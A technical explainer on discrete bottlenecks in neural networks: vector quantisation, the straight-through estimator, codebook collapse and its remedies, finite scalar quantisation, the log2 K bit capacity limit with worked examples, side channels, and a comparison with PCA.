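# Discrete information bottlenecks in neural networks: what a limit of log2 K bits does to a model

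## What a discrete bottleneck is and how it is trained

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network where one part can pass the next only one item from a finite list. The list, or codebook, holds K vectors (rows of numbers), which are learned during training along with the network's other weights. Engineers use discrete bottlenecks to turn images, speech and video into strings of whole numbers, which a language model can then process much as it processes text. Other researchers use them because a choice among K items conveys at most log2 K bits, and that limit might make the network keep only the information that matters.

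A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector into another using simple arithmetic and adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function scores the output, and lower is better. Training software works backwards from the loss through the layers, multiplying derivatives, to find how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters make up the gradient, and each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its derivative. This method needs a usable derivative at every layer. A discrete bottleneck does not have one, which causes much of the difficulty in training these models.

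### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) describe the general layout in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*. The layers before the bottleneck, called the encoder, turn an input into a vector z. The bottleneck passes a restricted version of z to the layers after it, called the decoder, which compute the output from it. The output can be anything, such as the phonemes in a recording or, in an autoencoder, a reconstruction of the input.

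A common way to restrict z is to shorten it, as principal component analysis (PCA) does by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. Vector quantisation (VQ) instead limits how many different values the vector can take. The VQ layer measures the distance from z to each of the K codebook vectors, picks the nearest, and passes it to the decoder in place of z. The code is the chosen vector's position in the codebook.

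Take a codebook of K = 4 vectors in two dimensions, and two inputs for which the encoder outputs (1.4, 0.5) and (2.5, 1.9).

| Codebook vector | Squared distance from (1.4, 0.5) | Squared distance from (2.5, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| c1 = (2, 1) | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| c2 = (−1, 2) | 8.01 | 12.26 |
| c3 = (−2, −1) | 13.81 | 28.66 |
| c4 = (1, −2) | 6.41 | 17.46 |

Both inputs get code 1, so the decoder receives (2, 1) in both cases and cannot recover any difference between them. The codebook divides the plane into four regions, one around each vector, and the code identifies only the region. Real models usually quantise many vectors per input, one for each patch of an image or each slice of a recording.

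### Getting a gradient past the lookup

If z moves from (1.4, 0.5) to (1.41, 0.5), the layer still outputs (2, 1), so the derivative is zero. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist on the borders between regions, where the output jumps. Training multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so a zero at this layer prevents the encoder from learning anything from the loss.

The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator. During the backward pass, the software copies the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output, as though the VQ layer had output z itself. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed it for units that output only 0 or 1. They call it "clearly a biased estimator". The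 estimated gradient is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer of such units, but not when it passes back through several layers.

In code the trick takes one line. If c is the nearest codebook vector, the layer outputs

z + sg(c − z)

where sg, the stop-gradient operation, leaves a value alone on the forward pass and treats it as a constant on the backward pass. Going forward, the two z's cancel and c remains. Going back, the bracket is a constant, so the derivative with respect to z is 1. Suppose the gradient at (2, 1) is (0.3, −0.2), meaning that the loss would fall if the first number were lower and the second higher. The encoder gets the same (0.3, −0.2), and training shifts z to the left and up. After enough such shifts z crosses a border, and the layer picks a different code.

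### The three-term loss

The estimator leaves one part of the model without instruction. Because c sits inside the stop-gradient, the task loss has no influence on the codebook vectors at all. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, therefore trained their model on a sum of three terms:

L = task loss + ‖sg(z) − c‖² + β ‖z − sg(c)‖²

The task loss trains the decoder and, through the straight-through copy, the encoder. The middle term, the codebook loss, holds z fixed and moves the chosen vector c towards it. The last term, the commitment loss, holds c fixed and moves the encoder's output towards c. Without this term, the encoder's outputs could keep growing if the codebook vectors trained more slowly than the encoder. The commitment loss's weight β was 0.25 in all their experiments, and results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

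In the example, the codebook loss and the unweighted commitment loss both equal 0.61, the squared distance from (1.4, 0.5) to (2, 1), but the codebook loss moves only c1 and the commitment loss moves only z. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss moves c1 from (2, 1) to (1.88, 0.9), while the weighted commitment loss on its own moves z from (1.4, 0.5) to about (1.43, 0.53). The vectors c2, c3 and c4 do not move.

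### From signal compression to the VQ-VAE

Vector quantisation was used to compress signals long before deep learning, and Robert Gray surveyed it in the *IEEE ASSP Magazine* in 1984. An encoder assigns each input vector a symbol, a channel carries the symbol, and a decoder looks up the corresponding reproduction vector. With M symbols, the system uses log2 M bits per vector, and the designer tries to minimise the average distortion at that rate. Designers built the codebook, the set of reproduction vectors, from sample data using an algorithm that Lloyd devised for single numbers and others extended to vectors in the late 1970s. The algorithm assigns each sample to the nearest codebook entry, moves each entry to the average of its samples, and repeats. Gray reported good voice coding at 800 bits per second and promising image quality at half a bit per pixel.

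The codebook loss does the same job as Lloyd's averaging step, in small increments. One large difference is that the vectors in a neural network come from an encoder that changes with every training step, while Gray's designers worked from a fixed set of training vectors.

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. Earlier methods for training discrete codes had performed worse than continuous ones, but the VQ-VAE did nearly as well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it needed 4.67 bits for each colour value of each pixel, against 4.51 for a continuous autoencoder and 5.14 for VIMCO, an older discrete method. The team also compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of codes with K = 512, or 9 bits per code. This took about a forty-third of the original bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly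 blurrier than the originals. They then trained a second network to predict the codes one after another, and generated new pictures by sampling codes and decoding them. Many image and speech generators still use this two-stage method, under the name of tokenisation.

### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information, help show how well a network uses its codebook. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report an outcome with the most efficient encoding. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If a friend watches the fair coin and always reports the result correctly, each report reveals 1 bit about the toss, whereas random reports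 reveal nothing. If the friend is right nine times in ten, each report reveals 0.53 bits, because 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain.

The codes of a VQ layer also have an entropy, which reaches its maximum of log2 K bits when all K vectors are used equally often. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. A perplexity of 16 means that the codes carry as much information as 16 equally common codes would, whatever the size of the codebook.

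### Codebook collapse

A network often uses far fewer than K of its codebook vectors, a problem called codebook collapse. Zeng and Shi (2026), in *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook*, trained an image autoencoder on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 codebook vectors and found 467 in use. With 10,240 vectors, the number in use fell to 280. The entropy of the codes also fell, from 8.81 to 8.07 bits, although the larger codebook allowed up to 13.3, and the reconstructions got worse. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) reports the same problem in a speech synthesiser, where a VQ layer with 4,096 vectors inside the speech encoder used only 963.

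In the worked example, a training step moved c1 and left the other three vectors unchanged, which is part of the explanation. Łańcucki and colleagues point out that a vector that no input selects gets no update, so it cannot move closer to the encoder's outputs. They also found that relative size matters. If the codebook vectors are much longer than the encoder's outputs, nearly every output is closest to the shortest codebook vector and is mapped to it.

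Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, emphasise the moving encoder's role in codebook collapse. As the encoder's outputs drift, idle vectors don't keep up and lose any inputs they had. The surviving vectors then fit the outputs less well, the copied gradient becomes less accurate, and the encoder drifts further. This loop is plausible, but it can't be the only cause, because collapse also happens when the encoder is fixed. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, trained different quantisers on the outputs of one frozen image encoder, and plain VQ still used just 0.2% of 65,536 codes. A bad starting position for the codebook seems to be enough. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives the same explanation. The nearest-vector rule doesn't guarantee that every vector's region contains an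 input, so collapse eases only if the codebook is spread out roughly as the encoder's outputs are.

### Remedies that keep a learned codebook

The most direct remedy is to reset idle vectors. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026), the training program counts how often each vector is the nearest over a recent window of data. If the count stays below a threshold, the program moves the vector to an average of recent encoder outputs, so that it is close to inputs. The resets improved reconstruction in both architectures tested. Łańcucki and colleagues rebuilt the whole codebook at intervals early in training by clustering a stored sample of encoder outputs. They combined this with rescaled encoder outputs and a faster learning rate for the codebook. On scans of old Dutch handwriting, with K = 4,096, the combination raised perplexity from 322 to 2,446.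 In a speech recogniser, it cut the phoneme error rate from 16.9% to 9.8%.

The other long-standing method, which van den Oord and colleagues described in an appendix, replaces the codebook loss with running averages. Each codebook vector has a running count of the encoder outputs assigned to it and a running sum of those outputs, and the vector is set to the sum divided by the count. Each update typically keeps 99% of the old values and mixes in 1% of the new. This makes training smoother, but Łańcucki and colleagues showed that it mostly amounts to giving each vector its own learning rate, and a vector with no inputs still has nothing to average. On the frozen encoder of Fang and colleagues, running averages raised codebook use from 0.2% to 65.5%. Lu and colleagues, who also used 65,536 codes but trained the encoder and codebook together, saw it rise only from 1.4% to 4.5%. The two set-ups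 differ in other ways too, but a smaller gain is what one would expect if encoder drift leaves more codes unused.

A newer family of methods makes every update reach every vector. In *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compute the codebook with a small auxiliary network, so that changing the network's shared parameters moves all the vectors at once. With a gradually falling learning rate, this kept a codebook of some 262,000 vectors in full use. After training they keep only the finished codebook, so the method adds no computation at run time. An even simpler change is to search for the nearest vector in fewer dimensions. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, going from 128 dimensions to 8 raised one model's codebook use from 1.4% to 100%.

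### Repairing the gradient

Other researchers change the straight-through estimator itself. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, object that it gives every point in a region the same gradient. In the worked example, (1.4, 0.5) and (2.5, 1.9) would get the same gradient even though they lie on different sides of c1. The rotation trick treats c1 as a rotated and rescaled copy of z, holds the rotation and scaling constant, and sends the gradient back through both. This turns the gradient for (1.4, 0.5) by about 7 degrees one way and the gradient for (2.5, 1.9) by about 11 degrees the other way. The gradient can then push points near the edge of a region into the region of an unused vector.

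The decoder's input is the same as before, so any benefit comes from training alone. In one image model with 8,192 vectors, the share of vectors in use rose from 15% to 86%, and in another with 16,384 it rose from 2% to 27%. In a third it rose from 0.3% to 2.2%, which is still collapse. When Fifty and colleagues gave the encoder the exact gradient at z, which requires a second pass through the decoder, reconstructions were worse than with the crude copy. They suspect that this trains the encoder for an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder has to work with quantised vectors.

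Researchers keep proposing further replacements, including *DiVeQ* (2025) and *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The latter moves z towards its codebook vector by a step of controllable size and updates all codes through shared parameters.

### Finite scalar quantisation

*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the learned codebook with a fixed grid. The encoder outputs only a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and the method squashes each one into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels. With three numbers and three levels each, an output of (1.4, 0.5, −0.2) becomes (0.89, 0.46, −0.20) after squashing and (1, 0, 0) after rounding, which is one of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results. Rounding has no useful derivative either, so finite scalar quantisation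 (FSQ) still uses the straight-through estimator, but it doesn't need the codebook loss, commitment loss, running averages or resets.

The grid has no learned vectors that could lag behind the encoder's outputs, and the task loss encourages the encoder to spread those outputs over many cells. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, FSQ used all of them where VQ used 81%, and image quality was practically the same. Across several vision tasks, FSQ scored 0.5% to 3% worse than VQ on the usual measures. With codebooks larger than about 1,000 entries, FSQ did better than the version of VQ that Mentzer and colleagues compared it with.

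In principle, a fixed grid is less efficient than a free codebook. Gray had stressed Shannon's result that coding numbers jointly as a vector can always beat coding them one at a time. A free codebook can put its vectors wherever the data are, while a grid also has to cover the empty corners. Mentzer and colleagues expected a powerful encoder and decoder to make up for this by fitting the data to the grid. Fang and colleagues tested quantisers on a frozen encoder, which can't adapt in this way. FSQ used all its codes but had a quantisation error of 0.272, compared with 0.217 for running-average VQ, which left a third of its codebook unused, and 0.201 for the best recent VQ method. Across thirteen quantisers, the error predicted the quality of the reconstructed images almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996), while the share of codes in use predicted it much less well (−0.54). Full use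 of the codes is therefore desirable, but a poor measure of how good they are. The frozen encoder put FSQ at a disadvantage, but several recent VQ methods also did slightly better than FSQ in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, where the encoders were trained from scratch.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

FSQ has become a common choice in speech synthesis. CosyVoice 2 switched to it after its VQ test, and *CosyVoice 3* (2025) kept it, at 25 codes per second. *PilotTTS* (2026) reuses that tokeniser unchanged, with its 6,561 possible codes. *TigerTTS* (2026), from November, uses four parallel FSQ groups of 512 codes each. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) also uses FSQ in its discrete tokenisers for video and images.

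Learned codebooks are still used, and so are the old remedies. *AffectCodec* (2026), a speech codec meant to preserve emotion, combines running averages, replacement of unused entries and the plain straight-through estimator. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) trains a running-average codebook of 256 vectors to encode robot actions. Some systems combine learned codebooks with FSQ. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) represents each slice of speech with one code from a learned codebook for the content and 36 FSQ values for the sound. *RubatoCodec* (2026) applies FSQ first and then fifteen layers of learned VQ, each of which encodes the error left by the layers before it.

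## How K possible codes limit a message to log2 K bits

A VQ layer may output a vector of hundreds of numbers, but it always chooses that vector from the same list of K vectors, so a message only identifies which one was chosen. Łańcucki and colleagues therefore put the limit at log2 K bits, regardless of how long the vectors are. The proof needs only entropy and mutual information. It also shows when a network transmits fewer bits than the limit, and the condition under which the limit holds.

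### The derivation

Let X be an input drawn at random from the data, and Z the code it gets. The mutual information between them is

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the code, and H(Z|X) is the average uncertainty about the code that remains once the input is known. H(Z|X) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most H(Z).

The second step puts a ceiling on H(Z). If code k occurs with probability p_k, the entropy is the average of log2(1/p_k). An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. The average of 1/p_k is the sum of p_k × 1/p_k over the codes in use. Each of those codes adds exactly 1, so the sum is at most K. Together, the two steps give

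I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log2 K

The first inequality becomes an equality when the input fully determines the code. An ordinary VQ layer always meets this condition because it chooses the nearest vector, which involves no chance. Some quantisers add random noise when they choose a code, so part of the entropy comes from the noise and carries no information about the input. The second inequality becomes an equality only when all K codes are equally common. For example, four codes with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, while the limit is 2 bits.

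Computer security researchers use the same identity to measure how much a program's visible output gives away about a secret input. For a program without randomness, the leak equals the entropy of the output (Aarhus University lecture slides, 2025).

The limit applies to the average information per message. With K = 2, a network could reserve one code for an event that occurs once in 1,024 inputs. That code carries 10 bits each time it appears, but the average over all inputs is 0.011 bits.

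### Why later layers cannot add information

Let Y be anything that the decoder computes from the code alone, such as a class label or a picture. There are two ways to add up what Z and Y together reveal about X, depending on which comes first:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The term I(X;Y|Z) is the information Y adds about X once Z is known. It is zero because Y depends on the input only through the code. The last term, I(X;Z|Y), can't be negative, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ log2 K. The first inequality is called the data processing inequality. A larger decoder can't raise this limit. If the decoder uses no random numbers, it has at most K different outputs, one for each code. An image generator that uses random numbers can produce endless variations on each code, but they contain no further information about the input.

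Suppose the inputs belong to 1,000 equally common classes, K = 16, and the decoder has to name the class from the code alone. It has one answer for each code, so it can name at most 16 classes. Inputs from the other classes always get a wrong answer, so the decoder is right at most 1.6% of the time, however good the encoder is. Guessing without a code would succeed 0.1% of the time. Perfect accuracy needs at least 1,000 codes, or just under 10 bits. If some classes are more common than others, the maximum accuracy is the combined share of the 16 most common classes.

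The argument would give a much weaker result if it counted bits instead of codes. For example, a channel with 1,000 possible symbols that reports the correct class half the time and a random wrong class otherwise conveys 3.98 bits on average. That is slightly less than the 4 bits that 16 codes can carry, but the channel's accuracy is 50%. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, criticised mutual information as a measure of leaks because its security guarantees are unsatisfactory. Smith's alternative, based on min-entropy, measures how much an observation improves the chance of guessing a secret on the first try. According to lecture slides from École Polytechnique, on both measures the greatest possible leak through a deterministic channel is the logarithm of the number of outputs. A codebook of K vectors therefore guarantees that a code carries at most log2 K bits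 on average and, unlike a limit on bits alone, that it improves the chance of a correct first guess at most K-fold.

### How capacity grows with more codes

Doubling the size of a single codebook adds only one bit of capacity, so going from 1,024 vectors to about a million raises the capacity from 10 bits to 20. Sending more codes per message adds the same capacity with far fewer vectors. G codes with K possibilities each allow K^G combinations, so a message can carry up to G log2 K bits.

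Multi-head quantisation is one way to use several codes in a message. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022), a study of messages between the modules of a network, splits a vector into G equal segments, replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook, and joins the results. With 15 segments and 30 possible codes for each, the capacity is 15 × log2 30 = 73.6 bits, or about 1.4 × 10²² different messages, from at most 450 stored vectors. The segments can also share one codebook of 30 vectors without changing the capacity.

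The speech model wav2vec 2.0 has two codebooks of 320 entries each. Vaessen and van Leeuwen (2024), in *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, count 320² = 102,400 possible combinations, or 16.6 bits per vector. The model produces 50 vectors per second of speech, so the total is about 832 bits per second.

Residual quantisation encodes a vector with several codebooks in turn. The first supplies the entry nearest to the vector, each later one encodes the error that remains, and the decoder adds up the chosen entries. *Task-Specific Audio Coding for Machines* (2025) gives the formulas. In the worked example of the previous section, (1.4, 0.5) and (2.5, 1.9) both got code 1, which stands for (2, 1). The errors are (−0.6, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). A second codebook with the entries (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 1) assigns these errors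 codes 1 and 2. The sums are now (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2), so the decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

Two residual codebooks of four entries each give 2 + 2 = 4 bits, just as two segments would. In general, M residual codebooks of K entries each give M log2 K bits. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *iEEG Can Help EEG*, use residual codebooks to clean up recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and point out that only M × K stored vectors are needed to provide K^M combinations.

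Codes carry fewer bits if their order doesn't matter. *Codebook Features* (2023) replaces each of a language model's internal vectors with an unordered set of k distinct codes from a codebook of 10,000. Eight codes in a fixed order would carry 106 bits. The same eight codes can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, so ignoring their order removes log2 40,320 ≈ 15 bits and leaves 91. A hundred unordered codes carry 804 bits, far fewer than the 16,384 bits that a vector of 1,024 numbers occupies at 16 bits each.

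A sequence of T codes can carry at most T log2 K bits. Fang and colleagues note that doubling the length of the sequence therefore uses as many bits as squaring the size of the codebook, although the two changes can lose different information.

| Design | Stored vectors | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One codebook of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Two codebooks of 320 (wav2vec 2.0) | 640 | 16.6 per vector |
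| 15 segments with 30 codes each | 450, or 30 if shared | 73.6 |
| 8 unordered codes from 10,000 | 10,000 | 91 |
| 32 × 32 grid of codes from 512 (a VQ-VAE picture) | 512 | 9,216 per picture |

Codebook size is therefore a poor guide to how narrow a bottleneck is. One of the larger codebooks in the table has the smallest capacity. A phonetic transcription of speech needs only about 39 bits per second, according to *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge* (2020). By default, the model in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) allowed 14 bits per vector and 50 vectors per second, or 700 bits per second, which is about 18 times what a transcription needs. At 50 vectors per second, even a codebook with two entries would allow 50 bits per second, still more than a transcription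 needs.

In a sequence, several codes together can also carry more information about one part of the input than a single code could, so only the total for the whole sequence is a firm limit. The encoder of Chorowski and colleagues reads a new slice of audio every 10 milliseconds and outputs a vector for every second slice. Each vector depends on 16 slices, so any one slice influences eight vectors, which together could carry up to 112 bits about it.

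### Nominal and effective capacity

The figures so far are nominal capacities, which depend only on how many codes are available. The effective capacity is the entropy of the codes the network uses. A codebook of 1,024 vectors has a nominal capacity of 10 bits, but if its perplexity is 64, the entropy is log2 64 = 6 bits, and a message carries at most 6 bits on average.

Codebook collapse is the extreme case of a gap between nominal and effective capacity, but the gap is often large in milder cases too. In the handwriting model of Łańcucki and colleagues, the remedies for collapse raised the effective capacity from 8.3 to 11.3 bits per code, out of a nominal 12. In their speech recogniser, the remedies raised it from 4 to 9.2 bits.

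Perplexity can still overstate the effective capacity when a message contains several codes. The entropy of two codes together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals the sum only if the codes are independent. Suppose a network has two codebooks of 16 entries, uses the entries equally often, and always repeats the first code as the second. Each codebook has the maximum perplexity of 16, and the nominal capacity is 8 bits, but the pair conveys only 4. Training in wav2vec 2.0 penalizes uneven use of the codes, but Vaessen and van Leeuwen compute the penalty for each codebook separately, so it doesn't penalize this duplication. Speech codes are also partly predictable from their neighbours, since a vowel usually lasts longer than one 20-millisecond slice.

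A fixed-length label for one of 1,024 codes takes 10 bits, regardless of how often that code occurs. Huffman coding gives common codes shorter labels than rare ones, which brings the average length close to the entropy. *Task-Specific Audio Coding for Machines* computes that entropy from the measured frequency of each code and discusses a training penalty that lowers it.

The nominal capacity of log2 K bits holds for any data, so a claim that certain information cannot get through should rest on it. A claim about how much information does get through requires the effective capacity, which is the entropy measured on a particular dataset. That entropy may not hold on another dataset, because noisy recordings might trigger codes that never occur in clean ones.

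A decoder may not use all the bits it receives. Łańcucki and colleagues measured how many bits it would take to describe the handwriting exactly, given the codes. Compared with ordinary training, the full set of remedies raised the entropy of the codes by 2.9 bits per code but shortened the remaining description by only about 1.7 bits for the 128 pixels that each code covers. They suggest that the decoder couldn't make full use of the extra information.

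### More codebooks for visual tokens

In *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, Zou, Li and colleagues (October 2026) examined how much extra capacity helps a language model answer questions about images. They froze an image encoder from the Qwen3 family so that every quantiser worked on the same vectors, each of which stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained several quantisers to reproduce these vectors, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that received the codes in place of the image. The score is the average over eight tests, which cover charts, scanned documents, diagrams, mathematics, reading text in photographs and general questions about pictures.

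Every codebook had 16,384 entries, so each code added 14 bits per patch. A single ordinary codebook scored 51.2, and the original unquantised vectors scored 64.6. The table shows the results with more codebooks. "Factorised" refers to a new method by Zou and colleagues.

| Codebooks | Nominal bits per patch | Residual | Multi-head | Factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59.8 | 57.5 | – |
| 4 | 56 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
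| 8 | 112 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 224 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

The first few codebooks brought large gains, especially for reading text. On OCRBench, a test of text recognition scored out of 1,000, going from one codebook to two residual ones raised the score from 367 to 563. With two other image encoders, going from one codebook to eight factorised ones raised the average score from 38.7 to 61.1 for one encoder and from 44.7 to 53.9 for the other. Doubling the number of codebooks from 8 to 16 added another 112 bits per patch, but it did not raise the residual quantiser's average score and raised the multi-head quantiser's by 0.2 points.

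Zou and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to what each added codebook encodes. In residual quantisation, later codebooks encode smaller and smaller errors. In multi-head quantisation, adding codebooks shortens the segment that each one encodes. Their factorised method instead gives each codebook its own fixed linear mixture of the whole vector. The mixtures stay the same length however many codebooks there are, and together they preserve the vector exactly until they are quantised. With this method the score kept rising, to slightly above that of the unquantised vectors. The levelling-off therefore comes from the two older designs and doesn't show that codes in general stop helping at 112 bits.

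There is strong evidence for diminishing returns but weaker evidence for a complete stop. Five of the residual quantiser's eight scores rose between 8 and 16 codebooks. The average stayed flat because the RealWorldQA score fell by 3.1 points; without that test, the average would have risen by about half a point. The factorised method gained 4.1 points on the same test, so some of its advantage may be due to chance. At 112 bits, the older methods were also already within 0.6 points of the unquantised vectors, which left little room for improvement. Test scores can't show whether the extra codes repeated earlier ones or carried detail that the questions didn't need. *dNaViT* (2026), a visual model from November that builds on this study, makes the same distinction between the codes available and the information they retain, and adds that greater capacity alone does not guarantee a faithful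 reconstruction.

### What the limit leaves free

Under this limit, the codebook vectors can have any length and any values, and replacing them all with different vectors leaves the capacity unchanged. Zou and colleagues gave the language model only the position numbers, not the vectors, and it learned a new vector for each number. They also tested a residual quantiser with eight codebooks, keeping every second code and leaving out the first, which captures the coarse structure. Adding up the remaining codebook vectors gave a poor copy of the original vector, with an error of 0.246 against 0.027 for a single ordinary codebook. The language model still scored 60.7 with these four codes, against 51.2 with the single code.

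A language model that learns its own vectors for the codes depends only on whether different contents get different codes. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that quantisation error almost perfectly predicts the quality of reconstructed images. But their decoder rebuilt each image from the codebook vectors, so errors in those vectors carried over into the image.

The limit of log2 K bits applies to what a message reveals about its input. It doesn't restrict how much computation the encoder and decoder do, and their trained parameters can hold far more information than a message. An encoder can use a billion operations to produce a one-bit answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A decoder can turn a single code into a detailed picture because its parameters supply the detail. If there were only 1,000 training pictures, 10 bits would be enough to identify each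 one, and a large enough decoder could store them all in its parameters and reproduce any of them from its code.

The limit also doesn't determine which information the code carries. With K = 2, there are 2^1000 ways to divide 1,000 pictures between the two codes. One separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones, another separates pictures by the brightness of the top left pixel, and both satisfy the one-bit limit. The loss, the architecture and the data determine which division the model learns. Zou and colleagues compared two single-codebook methods with 14 bits per patch each, which scored 51.2 and 41.9. The nominal capacity can't explain any of that gap, though different effective capacities might explain some of it.

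### Side channels

All of this assumes that the decoder gets information about the input only through the code. Many networks have a second route. If S stands for whatever else the decoder receives, the code and S together satisfy

I(X; Z, S) = I(X;S) + I(X;Z|S) ≤ I(X;S) + log2 K

The code can add at most log2 K bits to what the second route supplies. The second route has no such limit, so there can be far more than K different outputs.

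The speech autoencoder of Chorowski and colleagues deliberately gives its decoder two side channels in addition to the codes. The decoder produces the sound wave one sample at a time, and it receives the earlier samples and a vector that identifies the speaker. The codes therefore don't need to describe the speaker's voice, which leaves more bits for what was said. However, the decoder can learn to rely on the earlier samples and ignore the codes. Chorowski and colleagues consider VQ naturally resistant to this problem. In a continuous autoencoder with an information penalty, training can lower the loss by sending less information through the bottleneck. With VQ and a uniform prior over the codes, the penalty is a constant log K, so sending less information doesn't reduce it.

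Other side channels are accidental. Many networks contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are unrelated to residual quantisation. If such a connection bypasses the quantiser in the worked example, the next layer receives (1.4, 0.5) + (2, 1) = (3.4, 1.5) for one input and (2.5, 1.9) + (2, 1) = (4.5, 2.9) for the other. The sums differ even though both inputs have code 1. No two different encoder outputs give the same sum, so the bottleneck removes no information. A codebook can also be outside the main network's path from input to output. In wav2vec 2.0, the codes serve only as prediction targets during training, while the main network reads the unquantised vectors, so the 16.6-bit limit doesn't apply to its output.

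A language model that writes text has both a narrow discrete channel and a wide side channel. At each step, the model computes a long vector in its top layer, uses it to pick one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary V, and takes that token as input to the next step. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the token at about 15 bits and a typical top-layer vector of 2,560 numbers at 40,960 bits, though 40,960 bits is only the vector's storage size. The token usually carries less information about the vector than its own entropy, because the model picks it partly at random. If two tokens are equally likely, the random choice between them adds one bit of entropy but no information about the vector.

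The side channel is attention, which lets each layer read stored vectors from earlier positions in the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a layer can read only what lower layers produced at those positions, so results from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. They changed this by feeding the top-layer vector back in along with the token. Their models of about a billion parameters matched or came close to standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. The method's extra training passes may account for some of the gain. But on mathematics and programming tasks, the same trained model also did better with the feedback switched on than with it off, which suggests that the wider channel itself helps.

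## How the limit differs from PCA and other continuous bottlenecks

Most bottlenecks in neural networks are continuous. They pass on real numbers but restrict them, for example by allowing only a few or by adding noise. PCA, the simplest continuous bottleneck, limits the number of directions in which a message can vary, whereas VQ limits the number of different messages. A one-dimensional PCA bottleneck can send infinitely many messages, all on one line. A codebook of 1,024 vectors allows only 1,024 messages, though these can span up to 1,023 dimensions.

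### PCA and the limit on directions

PCA takes a set of vectors, subtracts their mean, and finds the d perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, give the formulas. If the columns of a matrix C are these directions, each with length 1, the encoder and decoder are

y = Cᵀz and ẑ = Cy

PCA's encoder reduces z to d numbers, its coordinates along d directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coordinate and adds the results. The directions that minimize the average squared error are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix with the d largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector, so the average squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

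No linear method that passes on d numbers has a smaller squared error than PCA. A linear encoder followed by a linear decoder multiplies its input by one matrix of rank at most d, so all its outputs lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. The closest point to z in that subspace is z's perpendicular projection, so the average error is at least the variance outside the subspace. PCA picks the subspace that leaves the least variance outside. An autoencoder made only of linear layers therefore can't have a smaller error than PCA, and a linear version of one model that infers actions from video performs PCA.

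### What a single real number can hold

Limiting the number of directions, as PCA does, doesn't limit the amount of information. The chapter *Rate Distortion Theory* in Cover and Thomas's textbook (1991) starts from the fact that an arbitrary real number takes infinitely many bits to describe. One real number can therefore encode two others. For example, an encoder can alternate the digits of 0.314 and 0.271 to make 0.321741, and a decoder can recover both numbers by reading every second digit. The same method works for numbers with infinitely many digits and for more than two numbers, so a bottleneck consisting of one noiseless real number can transmit a vector of any length without loss.

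*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) extends the idea with a smooth formula that can approximate any dataset, including sounds and pictures, to any accuracy by adjusting a single number. The digits of that number have to encode the whole dataset, so a larger dataset or a closer fit needs more digits.

PCA can't use such methods because it is linear, but a network with nonlinear layers could. Gradient training is unlikely to produce digit interleaving, since the combined number jumps whenever a digit changes. A network could more easily learn a curve that winds through the plane, passing close to most of the data, and send each point's approximate position along it. The more tightly the curve winds, the more precise the position has to be.

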